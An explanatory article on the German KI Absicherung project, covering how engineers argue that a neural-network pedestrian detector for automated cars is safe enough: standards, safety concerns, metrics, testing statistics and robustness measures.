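# KI Absicherung: arguing that a neural-network pedestrian detector is safe enough

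## Why existing car-safety standards did not suffice for a neural pedestrian detector

KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance") was a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Carmakers, suppliers and research institutes used it to develop a method for arguing that a pedestrian detector based on a deep neural network (DNN) is acceptably safe. Automated cars in town traffic increasingly depend on DNNs to detect people on the road. A DNN is a layered model that learns its behaviour from data, but the safety standards the car industry relied on in 2019 assumed software that follows rules written by a programmer. Most of the project's work follows from that mismatch.

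### No complete specification

Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. A rule that requires an upright figure on two legs misses a person in a wheelchair and accepts a shop-window dummy, and every fix brings new exceptions. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that such functions may be "inherently unspecifiable", a point they credit to a 2012 paper by Spanfelner and colleagues. Because rules capture a category like "pedestrian" only in part, engineers also need examples. They show a network many labelled images and let a training procedure adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

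The training images then replace the usual specification, and they are a poor substitute. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) points out that a specification covers a potentially infinite number of inputs, including ones nobody has seen, while a training set covers only the examples in it and may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are rare on the road, so they tend to be rare in the data too. Success on the training images is not a check either, because training fits the network to those images.

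Engineers can still write a partial specification. They can require in general terms that the component identify pedestrians, specify what the training data must contain, and add known facts about the world. Salay and colleagues give the example of a height limit. If no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, software can discard any detection that is. This filter removes some false alarms but does not help detect pedestrians the network misses.

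### Safety as a documented argument

Both standards discussed below require developers to justify their safety claim in an assurance case, often called a "safety case". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. For conventional software, much of that argument consists of showing that the program meets its specification, but developers of a DNN have to support the argument in other ways.

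Goal structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a diagram language for setting such arguments out. A minimal example needs three boxes:

- a **goal**, drawn as a rectangle, holds a claim: "The detector finds pedestrians up to 40 metres away";
- a **context**, drawn as a rounded box, limits the claim: "Urban junctions, daylight, dry weather";
- a **solution**, drawn as a circle, refers to the evidence: "Report on tests with 10,000 images from such junctions".

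A solid arrow runs from the goal to the evidence that supports it, and a hollow arrow runs from the goal to its context. A reviewer might ask whether the images included children, or people half hidden behind parked cars. The author might then split the claim into separate goals for adults, children and partly hidden people, each with its own tests. The author would explain why these smaller claims together establish the larger one in a fourth kind of box, the **strategy**, drawn as a parallelogram between the original goal and the new ones. The notation helps critics find weak points in an argument, but the working group warns that it only documents the argument and does not make it true.

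### What ISO 26262 requires, and how little of it fits a DNN

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list combinations of malfunction and driving situation. One example, from the consultancy Kugler Maag, is headlights that go out at night on a winding country road. Engineers rate each combination for severity (how bad the injury could be), exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (whether someone can still avert the harm).

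The three ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. A pedestrian detector in a highly automated car seems to rate poorly on all three. A collision can kill, and in town the car meets pedestrians on nearly every trip. The Munich institute fortiss notes in *KI Absicherung* that the car must also stay safe without a driver to take over in an emergency.

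Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard. The goal is assigned the hazard's level, as are the system requirements and then the software requirements derived from it. Engineers check each step of the design against the specification from the previous step. The level also determines how strongly Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, recommends particular methods. For example, graceful degradation, in which a system keeps up a reduced service after a fault, is recommended at levels A and B and strongly recommended at C and D.

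Salay and colleagues counted 75 such software techniques and examined the 34 that apply to single software units. About 40 per cent of these do not apply to machine learning. One rule, for instance, forbids reusing variable names, and a trained network has no equivalent of those. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the implementation together. Some carry over. Testers can check boundary values without knowing how a component works inside, and they can inject faults into a network by breaking links or changing weights at random. But most of the strongly recommended techniques that carry over are for the lower integrity levels, which are unlikely to apply to a pedestrian detector.

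A year later, Salay and Czarnecki now counted 83 methods and asked how much checking is still possible when the software lacks either a specification or an internal structure that people can interpret. They weighted each recommended method 1 and each highly recommended method 2, calculated the share of the total weight that remained usable, and averaged it over the four levels.

| Condition | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
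|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A DNN that detects pedestrians has both defects. The analysis has no row for that combination, but the share of usable methods cannot exceed the smaller figure in each column. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods are therefore usable.

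Both analyses used the 2011 edition. A second edition followed in December 2018, but *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021), a Volkswagen presentation about the project, still listed the standard as having no defined content on machine learning. The second edition remains current. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (Ward, 2025) gave the end of 2027 as the date for the third edition, and in mid-2026 ISO still listed at least one part of it as a working draft.

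Adding methods for neural networks to the list would not have been enough on its own. ISO 26262 controls software risk by requiring rigorous development and sets no failure rate that software must meet. This makes sense for a hand-written program, where a fault is a mistake that careful work can find and remove. But a trained network still has an error rate when nobody has made a mistake. If it fails to detect a woman under an umbrella, the camera, chip and code may all have worked as designed, so nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Part 6 of the standard does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018).

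### What SOTIF adds, and what it leaves open

The case of the overlooked woman falls under ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are weaknesses in what the developers specified or in how well the system performs, and they can lead to a hazard even when every part works. A circumstance that exposes such a weakness, like the umbrella, is a triggering condition. ISO 21448 also covers misuse that developers could reasonably foresee, while ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. The first full edition of ISO 21448 came out in June 2022, the project's last month, so project members had to work from preliminary versions.

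SOTIF sorts driving scenarios by whether the system handles them safely and whether engineers know about them. If engineers discover that the detector misses people against a low sun, that is a known unsafe scenario. They can retrain the network, add a second type of sensor, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. If the fix works, the scenario becomes a known safe one. Developers can only search for unknown unsafe scenarios and try to leave as few as possible.

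On real roads that search is slow, even for a kind of situation that somebody has already thought to look for. Gimm and Schicktanz (2022), in *KI Absicherung*, the German Aerospace Center (DLR)'s final report on its share of the project, analysed two weeks of traffic at a research junction in Braunschweig. Of about 700,000 recorded road users, 408 were motor vehicles making a prohibited U-turn. Such a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the same point within two seconds of each other in only seven encounters.

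SOTIF also requires an acceptance criterion for each hazard, a quantified limit that the function must meet for its remaining risk to be tolerable. The standard gives no values, so developers have to decide how often a car may fail to react to a pedestrian, and then work out what that implies for one network inside the car. The second step is hard because the share of pedestrians found per image does not translate directly into a rate of accidents. Hüger gives a working rate of 20 cycles per second for the automated driving system, so a pedestrian in view for three seconds appears in about 60 images. A car can cope with a miss in one of them, but perhaps not in twenty in a row, and misses are likely to come in runs because consecutive images look much alike.

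Salay and Czarnecki had noticed a related gap while the standard was still in preparation. The draft covered performance limits in the hazard analysis and in tests of the whole vehicle, but it had no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262, which sets requirements for software development. Although the draft fitted the problem, a team building a DNN still had to rely on ISO 26262 for detailed software methods, most of which did not fit.

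### The project and its test object

KI Absicherung aimed to fill that gap. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) initiated the project, Volkswagen led it, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for intelligent analysis and information systems, was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. The budget was 41 million euros, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs paid 19.2 million.

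Accounts of the project's size differ because they count different participants. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022) lists 24 partners and, separately, three external technology partners and a project management company. Together these make 28, the number Fraunhofer IKS gives in *AI assurance*. Membership also changed during the project. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Absicherung* (2020) named 25 partners, three of which had left by the end, while two others had joined.

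The consortium divided the work into five subprojects. The first built the pedestrian detectors, and the second generated synthetic images for training and testing them. The third assembled methods for measuring and reducing the networks' weaknesses, which the project catalogued as "safety concerns". The fourth worked on the assurance case, and the fifth managed the project and handled contact with standards bodies.

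The detectors had to stand in for the state of the art, so the project built several. The basic task was to find pedestrians in the images of a single camera, frame by frame, at urban junctions. Hüger lists five types of network and who supplied each:

- semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "person" or "road" (Intel);
- instance segmentation, which also separates one person from the next (ZF);
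- detection with flat bounding boxes, rectangles drawn around each pedestrian (Opel);
- detection with three-dimensional boxes, which also place the pedestrian in space (BMW);
- estimation of body pose in three dimensions (Heidelberg University).

The partners trained and tested these networks mainly on computer-generated street scenes. Gimm and Schicktanz explain that people have to label real images of pedestrians by hand and that European privacy law restricts filming in public, whereas a simulator produces correct labels with each image and can repeat a dangerous manoeuvre any number of times. However, a simulated street contains only what its makers put there, and the project found that its synthetic data sets held fewer pedestrians than comparable real ones. DLR then counted road users at the Braunschweig junction, where pedestrians made up 5.2 to 5.8 per cent of the total, and the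 partners used its findings when specifying further batches of images.

Each network in the project was part of a larger system. In the architecture that Hüger shows, pre-processing prepares the camera image for the DNN, post-processing turns the network's raw output into detections, and a plausibility check examines the result, for example by comparing it with earlier images or with radar. A monitor supervises operation. These components matter for the safety argument because a later stage may catch the network's errors. Gimm and Schicktanz report that the team responsible for the safety argument started from the premise that an AI function is hard to defend as safe without additional measures.

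*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's approach as risk-based, with an assurance case built from evidence. The project sought an industry consensus on this method, and *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) presents pedestrian detection as the example for demonstrating it. When the project ended, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project had created such a consensus. This claim covers only the project's members, who included four carmakers, two of them (Volkswagen and Audi) from the same group. A wider consensus depended on others adopting the method. The partners took it into the drafting of ISO/PAS 8800, a later ISO document on AI in road vehicles, and a successor project, Safe AI Engineering, began in 2025.

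The team never planned to certify a product. According to Gimm and Schicktanz, it developed its safety argument as an example and did not claim to completely prove the safety of any specific pedestrian detector.

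## Safety concerns: what can make neural-network perception unsafe

To argue that a pedestrian detector is safe enough, engineers need to know what could make it unsafe. KI Absicherung listed these possible causes as safety concerns. Most of the list came from four engineers at the supplier Bosch, who published it in January 2020 with some of the project's funding.

### From a safety concern to a hazard

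In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch define a safety concern as an underlying issue that may harm a system's safety. A concern either causes a weakness in the network directly or makes the network so opaque that engineers struggle to assess its safety.

Several steps separate a concern from an accident. Suppose a team trains a detector for an automatic emergency brake, and hardly any of the training images show rain:

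- The **safety concern** is that the training data do not represent the roads where the car will drive.
- The **functional insufficiency** is that the trained network is poor at finding people in rain. It has this weakness on dry days too, but nobody notices.
- The **triggering condition** is rain on the road.
- The **error** is a wrong output: a woman is crossing, and the network reports no pedestrian.
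- The **failure** is wrong behaviour by the whole car, which does not brake.
- The **hazard** is the danger that results, a car moving at full speed towards a person.

*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) gives the shortage of rainy images as an example. It also describes the opposite error, in which the network detects a pedestrian who is not there, the car brakes, and the car behind hits it.

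Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) point out in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* that an error by the network need not cause the whole system to fail. If the network misses a pedestrian in a single image, tracking software or radar may compensate.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that engineers need to know why a network misses pedestrians, because the same error can have different causes that need different remedies. More rainy training images should help with the woman in the rain, but they will do little for a pedestrian the network misses because somebody has put up a pattern designed to confuse it. Concerns also carry over from one project to the next, whereas remedies usually have to be adapted to each system.

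### The nine concerns of 2020

**Unrepresentative data** are the concern in the rain example. Nobody knows the full range of street scenes in advance, so engineers approximate it with factors they can name, such as daylight, weather and the appearance of objects. But the network works on pixels, and these factors may leave out pixel-level differences that affect detection. Vehicles also differ, so a detector trained on images from a low car may do worse in a tall van, where the camera looks down on pedestrians.

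**Drift over time** makes even a perfect data set outdated. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many data sets lack. A detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, although scooters move much faster than people on foot.

**Rare critical situations**, such as a person lying in the road after a fall, seldom appear in recorded driving. Engineers can stage them, but adding staged scenes to the main test set distorts its statistics. A test result carries over to the road only if the training images, test images and road scenes are independent samples from the same distribution. Putting the staged scenes in a separate test set avoids this problem, but engineers still have to guess which scenes will be unusual for the network, since a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual at the level of pixels.

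**Incomprehensible behaviour** arises because training produces a very large number of internal features, most of which mean nothing to people. A network may, for example, rely on only part of a pedestrian's body and miss anyone who has that part hidden behind a parked car. Engineers cannot find this reliance by reading the network as they would a program. For the same reason, they cannot use much of the usual safety analysis, such as fault trees, which trace a possible accident back to its causes.

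A network can attach **unreliable confidence** scores to its answers. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 90 per cent are correct. Networks trained in the standard way tend to be overconfident, and many common designs can give very high scores to images unlike anything in the training data. If the camera network gives "road empty" a score of 99 per cent while the radar detects an obstacle, software that weights the two results by confidence may ignore the radar and miss a pedestrian.

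**Brittleness** means that a small change in the image can cause a large change in the output. Noise, weather or a slight rotation may be enough. Attackers can also design such changes. Willers and colleagues worry most about stickers and patches placed in the street, because these work without hacking into a car. In video, a brittle detector can find a pedestrian in one frame and miss them in the next, although the scene has barely changed.

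**Leakage between training and test data** makes a network look better than it is. Two video frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network is tested on almost the same image it was trained on. Developers also cause leakage when they keep adjusting a network until it does well on the same test images.

**Label quality** affects both training and testing. If the people who label the images overlook children half hidden behind cars, the network learns to overlook them too. Because the test labels omit the same kind of children, the test does not count these misses as errors.

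**Metrics blind to safety** count every pedestrian equally. Willers and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car needs a minute to get there, so the miss hardly matters, yet a standard metric counts it as heavily as a miss directly in front of the car. They conclude that such metrics make a network look less safe than it is. The metrics can also make a network look safer than it is. A detector that finds 99 distant pedestrians but misses the one in front of the car still scores 99 per cent.

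Willers and colleagues pair each concern with the countermeasures they consider promising:

| Safety concern | Proposed mitigations |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Planned data collection, reliable confidence scores, testing, analysis of test results, labelling guidelines |
| Drift over time | Reliable confidence scores, continued learning and updates |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Grey-box methods |
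| Rare critical situations | Planned data collection, reliable confidence scores, testing, analysis of test results, continued learning and updates |
| Unreliable confidence | Methods for reliable confidence scores, grey-box methods, testing |
| Brittleness | Reliable confidence scores, defences against specified attacks, testing, analysis of test results, continued learning and updates |
| Leakage | Rules for dividing the data |
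| Label quality | Labelling guidelines |
| Metrics blind to safety | Metrics weighted by relevance to safety |

Reliable confidence scores appear in five rows, including the one for unreliable confidence. If developers cannot make the scores reliable, they also lose a safeguard against unrepresentative data, drift, rare situations and brittleness. Incomprehensible behaviour has only one entry, grey-box methods, which give a partial view into the network, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced its answer. Willers and colleagues thought a full view was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

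### Two other lists, and how the project merged them

Sämann and colleagues, who worked at the supplier Valeo and at Volkswagen, start one step later in the chain. They list five insufficiencies of the network:

- **lack of generalisation**: accuracy falls when the scenes differ from the training data, as when a network trained on European-looking cities is used in Asia;
- **lack of robustness**: accuracy falls when something disturbs the image, such as dirt or smashed insects on the lens;
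- **lack of explainability**: nobody can establish which features and rules led to an answer;
- **lack of plausibility**: the output contradicts basic knowledge, for example by including a pedestrian of impossible size;
- **lack of efficiency**: the network needs too much time, memory or computing power.

None of the nine concerns covers efficiency, but it matters for safety. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost three metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. A network that needs a lot of computing power may also leave none on the car's computer for a second network to check it.

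Sämann and colleagues trace the insufficiencies to inherited causes, which lie in the technology itself, and acquired causes, which arise during development. They take the inherited causes as given and work on the acquired ones, such as an unbalanced data set. Their categories sometimes overlap, since they place changes in weather under generalisation and raindrops on the sensor under robustness, and rain can involve both.

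Schwalbe and colleagues instead group the weaknesses by how they affect the safety argument. The black-box property affects it indirectly, because people cannot inspect a network they do not understand. Failures to generalise can directly cause dangerous errors, and come in three kinds. A simple failure occurs when conditions such as the weather differ from those in most of the training data. Faulty internal logic means that the network has learned a wrong rule, such as predicting a pedestrian below every traffic light because people often stood there in the training images. Instability means that slight changes to an image, some invisible to people, alter the output.

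The distinction helps developers choose a remedy. If a detector simply fails in rain, training it on more rainy images may fix the problem. But if it has wrongly learned to associate traffic lights with pedestrians, more images of people waiting at traffic lights would only reinforce the error. The developers would need images that break the pattern, such as traffic lights with nobody beneath them.

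Hüger names these three papers as the basis of the project's own list, which groups the concerns under data, characteristics of the DNN, and metrics. Schwalbe (2023) gives the list's twelve entries in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*. Nine are the concerns from Bosch, and a tenth is an inadequate specification of the operational design domain (ODD). The other two, insufficient plausibility and lack of efficiency, match insufficiencies named by Sämann and colleagues. Lack of efficiency fitted none of the three groups and went under "others".

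In the project's version of the chain, lack of generalisation is the functional insufficiency that the twelve concerns lead to, not one of the concerns. This separates causes from effects better than the earlier lists did, but not completely, because the concerns still include implausible output, which is an error rather than a cause of one. Abrecht and colleagues report that the project used the concerns to structure its safety argument and to develop countermeasures.

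### From nine concerns to fourteen

Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, revised the original list after discussions with safety and AI experts. Two of them had helped to write it. They kept six concerns, in some cases under new names, and broadened those about confidence and metrics. They split unrepresentative data into four:

- engineers can specify the ODD only in limited detail;
- the data may not cover the whole ODD;
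- the data may contain biases, for example because they show few wheelchair users;
- the data may come from a different domain, such as another type of camera or a simulator.

Two concerns are new. First, choices made while building the network can have unwanted side effects. For example, training a network to resist attacks may reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. A common training objective also gives no extra weight to dangerous mistakes, so confusing a person with the road counts no more than confusing a bus with a truck. Second, what developers intend, what they specify and what the network does may not match. Two networks can perform equally well in training and still have quite different weaknesses.

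The fourteen concerns fall into four categories: the open world in which the car drives, data preparation, the characteristics of the DNN, and analysis and evaluation. The first and last categories apply to any component of an automated car. Abrecht and colleagues grouped the concerns this way partly to help different teams in a company divide the work.

They also narrowed the definition of a safety concern to the source of a functional insufficiency. Incomprehensibility fits this definition poorly, because a network that nobody understands may still detect every pedestrian. They keep it on the list because it limits the evidence engineers can offer for safety, which the second half of the 2020 definition covered.

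### A procedure for other autonomous systems

Engineers cannot tell from a list of safety concerns alone when they have done enough to address them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) builds a procedure around such a list. It uses the example of a driverless regional train from safe.trAIn, a research project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer's final report.

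The procedure has four steps. A team of safety, AI and railway experts selects the concerns that apply to the system. They break each concern into specific goals. For each goal they write "verifiable requirements", which the system either meets or does not. They then apply metrics and countermeasures, at the appropriate stages of development and operation, until the system meets every requirement. The results go into a table that an auditor can filter, for example by stage of development.

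One component of the train is a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. Its labels can go wrong if one person marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require clear guidelines, a knowledge test for the labellers, and a human check of more than x per cent of the labels. They also propose an experiment to find out how much bad labels matter. The team trains the same model once with accurate labels and once with deliberately inaccurate ones, then tests both versions on separate, accurately labelled images. The requirement is

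|P(accurate) − P(inaccurate)| ≤ ε

where P is the performance of each version and ε is the largest difference the team will accept. Performance here means the overlap between the predicted and the labelled track, divided by the total area that the two cover together.

For robustness, the team lists conditions such as sensor noise, bad weather and dust on the lens, and sets a minimum performance for each. Because that list may be incomplete, Schnitzer and colleagues add a search for unknown conditions that degrade performance. They leave out deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis rated them extremely unlikely.

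The procedure makes gaps visible, since a concern without a requirement or a countermeasure leaves an empty cell in the table. Schnitzer and colleagues say it aims to show the "absence" of safety concerns, which is too strong because a network that meets its robustness requirements can still be brittle under other conditions. Schnitzer and colleagues leave each team to set x and ε, and they acknowledge that the procedure does not estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. Breaking a broad concern into smaller goals may also leave part of it uncovered.

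### The completeness objection

A safety argument built on a list of concerns holds only if the developers have dealt with every concern on the list and the list contains every concern that matters. Tests can support the first condition, but they cannot show that the list is complete.

The history of the lists supports this objection. The original list of nine concerns grew to twelve in the project and fourteen at Bosch, and some of the additions had been relevant all along. For example, developers already had to choose a training objective in 2020, but an argument based on the nine concerns could have omitted the side effects of that choice. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of DNN Limitations in AD* (2026), there is still no common classification, and its own assessment uses the five categories of Sämann and colleagues.

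Sämann and colleagues do claim that those five categories are comprehensive. Categories that broad may come close, since almost any mistake on a new image can count as a lack of generalisation. But they also give engineers less guidance on what to look for.

The safety argument does not have to rest on the list alone. Willers and colleagues and Schwalbe and colleagues both distinguish verification, which deals with known weaknesses, from validation, which looks for unknown ones. Engineers might verify the detector by testing it on rainy images, and validate it by running it on a large random sample of real driving to see what goes wrong. Abrecht and colleagues add that every automated car faces unknown dangers, with or without a DNN. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring the cars in use.

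This reply means developers no longer need a complete list, only good evidence that whatever is missing from it causes harm rarely enough. But that evidence is hard to get, because random driving turns up unknown problems only by chance. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying in the road, a random sample of 10,000 independent encounters has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case. The team would need about 30,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one, and they could learn little from a single case about how often the detector misses such people. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that verification and validation alone cannot give enough confidence in a DNN. They also want evidence from careful development and from safeguards elsewhere in the car.

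Validation can also miss an unlisted concern, because it reveals one only if somebody recognises the resulting errors as errors. When labellers overlook half-hidden children, a detector that overlooks them too makes no recorded mistake, however much more driving data the team collects. Engineers know to check label quality because it is on the list, but an unlisted flaw in the evaluation could hide errors in the same way. Monitoring might still expose that flaw, though only after the cars were on the road.

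## Metrics, safety measures and the evidence they yield

Suppose a detector finds 970 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a set of test images. To support a safety claim with that figure, somebody must establish which pedestrians the images show, which of the 30 misses would matter on the road, and how many misses the car can tolerate. Gimm and Schicktanz describe the core of KI Absicherung as defining ways to measure the effectiveness of methods for analysing and improving a DNN.

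### When a test result counts as evidence

According to Schwalbe, a test supports a claim only if the method measures what the claim is about and has a record of working, and the testers apply it correctly. For a claim about performance, they also need a suitable metric, test images that represent the road, and enough images for a statistically significant result. Their assumptions about the network's surroundings must hold too, since a test with a clean lens is poor evidence of how the network performs when the lens is dirty.

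Project members sorted the evidence for an assurance case into four categories:

| Category | Question | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rates | How often does the network still fail? | Share of pedestrians missed in a test |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Does the network have a particular weakness? | Drop in accuracy on noisy images |
| Design-time controls | Did a measure taken during development work? | Accuracy before and after a change in training |
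| Operation-time controls | Does a safeguard in the moving car work? | Share of unfamiliar images that a monitor catches |

No category is enough by itself. A low miss rate on clear images means little if another test shows that slight noise makes the detector miss pedestrians.

### Failure rates and misleading averages

Before counting failures, testers have to decide what counts as a detection. The usual measure is **intersection-over-union** (IoU), the area where the predicted and labelled boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by half its width, the overlap is half a box and the total is one and a half, so the IoU is one third.

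Many tests count a detection as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5. The shifted box falls below that threshold, so the test records two errors. The pedestrian is a **false negative**, a real person without a matching detection, and the box is a false positive, a detection without a matching person. With a threshold of 0.3, the same output would have been correct, so a test report has to include a justification for its threshold.

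**Mean performance** averages a score over a whole test set, and often over several classes of object. This average can mislead. In an invented example, two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians, 200 within the car's stopping distance and 800 beyond it.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses beyond stopping distance | 95 of 800 | 60 of 800 |
| Misses within stopping distance | 5 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
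| Overall miss rate | 10% | 8% |
| Miss rate within stopping distance | 2.5% | 10% |

Most of the pedestrians that each detector misses are far away. Detector B has the better average, but it misses four times as many of the pedestrians the car is about to reach.

*Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) builds stopping distance into the metric. The dissertation calculates the distance a car needs for an emergency stop, allowing for processing time, a slippery road and a safety margin. The results it reports are 24 metres from 30 km/h and 48 metres from 50 km/h, although calculating from the values it lists gives 22 and 45 metres. Feifel then calculates separate miss rates for clearly visible pedestrians in the nearer and farther zones.

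"Clearly visible" excludes people who are more than about half hidden. This makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but it also excludes a child stepping out from behind a parked car. Feifel treats a pedestrian hidden behind a detected one as safe because the car already plans around the person in front, but this holds only while the two pedestrians stay together.

### How much testing would be enough

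The most direct evidence would be a test large enough to measure the failure rate itself. If the detector misses a pedestrian with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that a perfect test result still leaves plausible. For small p, the solution is close to

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a miss, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a miss, or about 4.7 million with one miss.

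A camera that delivers 20 images per second records three million frames in under 42 hours, but video frames are not independent. At about 60 frames per pedestrian, they show only 50,000 encounters. In the worst case, the detector either succeeds or fails on all 60 frames of an encounter, and the test then supports a limit on the failure rate of only about one in 17,000. Encounters on the same street on the same evening also share light and weather, which weakens the result further.

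Retraining adds another difficulty, because trials run before it tested a different network. Hüger argues that test driving alone cannot make a plausible case for safety, particularly when the software keeps changing.

On single images, published detectors miss far more pedestrians than a limit near one in a million would allow. Feifel lists eleven detectors with miss rates of 8.7 to 12.0 per cent on CityPersons, a standard set of real street scenes. Each figure is an average over nine settings, ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image, and excludes small and heavily hidden pedestrians. Such a limit could only apply to the whole system, including tracking and other sensors, and testers would still have to show that those components do not fail on the same people.

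Project members therefore did not expect tests alone to yield a reliable failure rate. The other three categories are meant to justify applying test results to untested situations.

### Brittleness from requirement to result

Brittleness is an example of how the project meant to connect a concern with evidence. Hüger starts from a requirement that the network maintain its performance under reasonable perturbations. Engineers use the ODD, the camera's specifications and an analysis of the data to determine which perturbations are reasonable. If a camera produces grainy images at dusk, for example, they test the network with a matching amount of noise.

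The metric is the network's performance on corrupted images. Testers use recordings of real disturbances and also add artificial noise, blur, colour shifts or rain to clean images. They then compare the network's score with the required score.

One **measure** is AugMix, a training technique that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019. It alters each training image in several random ways, such as rotating it or changing its colours, and blends the results with the original. An extra term in the training objective penalises the network when its outputs for the original and altered versions differ. Hüger reports better robustness in tests on 14 types of corruption that were not used in training. Testing on unseen corruptions matters because a network that has learned to handle one kind of noise can still fail on another.

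The project's other example filters the image before it reaches the network. Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, studied adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes that an attacker calculates to mislead a network. They converted attacked images into frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across the picture. The perturbations for one network, ICNet, formed a grid that looked much the same whatever the image or type of attack, while those for another, FCN, formed a box.

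Because the pattern is stable, a fixed filter can weaken it. At each frequency, a Wiener filter multiplies the image by

G = |X|² / (|X|² + |R|²)

where |X|² is the power of the clean image and |R|² that of the perturbation. If the image is nine times as strong as the perturbation, the filter keeps 90 per cent of the signal. If they are equally strong, it keeps half. Kapoor and colleagues averaged G over 2,975 training images and several attacks. In use, software converts each camera image into frequencies, applies the filter, converts the image back and passes it to the network.

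They measured the effect on 500 other images from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities. The score was mean IoU, which here is the overlap between predicted and labelled pixels, averaged over all classes.

| | ICNet | FCN |
|---|---|---|
| Score on clean images, without filter | 67.25% | 48.48% |
| Average gain under attack, filter built from all attacks | about 6 points | about 3 points |
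| Average gain under attack, filter built from one attack | about 8 points | 3.36 points |

The filter lowered performance on clean images by only 0.5 points. The filter built from a single attack did better than the combined one, although most of the attacks in the test had not been used to build it. Kapoor and colleagues also tried an attack designed to get around such filters, and the combined filter still did better than all five existing methods they compared it with.

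These results are good evidence that the filter reduces the damage from the tested attacks with little downside. They are much weaker evidence that the network meets Hüger's requirement, which concerns the disturbances a car should expect in its ODD, because Kapoor and colleagues did not test rain, dirt on the lens or stickers in the street. A gain of six points also does not show that the attacked network performs well enough, and an average over all classes could rise because the network recognises more road and sky rather than more pedestrians. Finally, the pattern changed when Kapoor and colleagues changed how ICNet resizes images internally, so a redesigned network would need a new filter and a new test.

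### Evidence from design

Some design measures help engineers find weaknesses they had not thought to test. Project members used a visual-analytics tool that lists every pedestrian in a test set with properties such as size, position and detection quality. An analyst can plot any two properties against each other, draw a box around unusual points and look at the corresponding images.

One study plotted each pedestrian's size in the image against the IoU. Larger pedestrians generally scored better, as expected, but a few large ones scored badly. Some of these were cyclists labelled as pedestrians. This suggested that the network was poor at detecting cyclists, which the analyst could check by comparing cyclists with walkers of the same size. The finding also raises the question of whether the specification counts cyclists as pedestrians. If it does, the training data may need more of them,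 and if not, the labels are wrong.

Other measures aim to improve the network directly. *KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the supplier Valeo's final report on its share of the project, describes three networks trained in the same way on the same data. Their mean IoU on a public set of driving images was 56.6, 57.7 and 57.7 per cent. Averaging their outputs raised it to 59.1 per cent but required running all three networks in the car. Valeo then averaged the internal weights from four stages of a single network's training, which gave 59.0 per cent without extra computing time on the road. In fog, snow and darkness, for which Valeo had made no adjustments, averaging the outputs of three or more networks worked better than averaging weights.

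The gain over the best single network was 1.4 points, while the three supposedly equivalent networks differed by 1.1 points. One comparison cannot show how much of the gain would remain if the networks were retrained.

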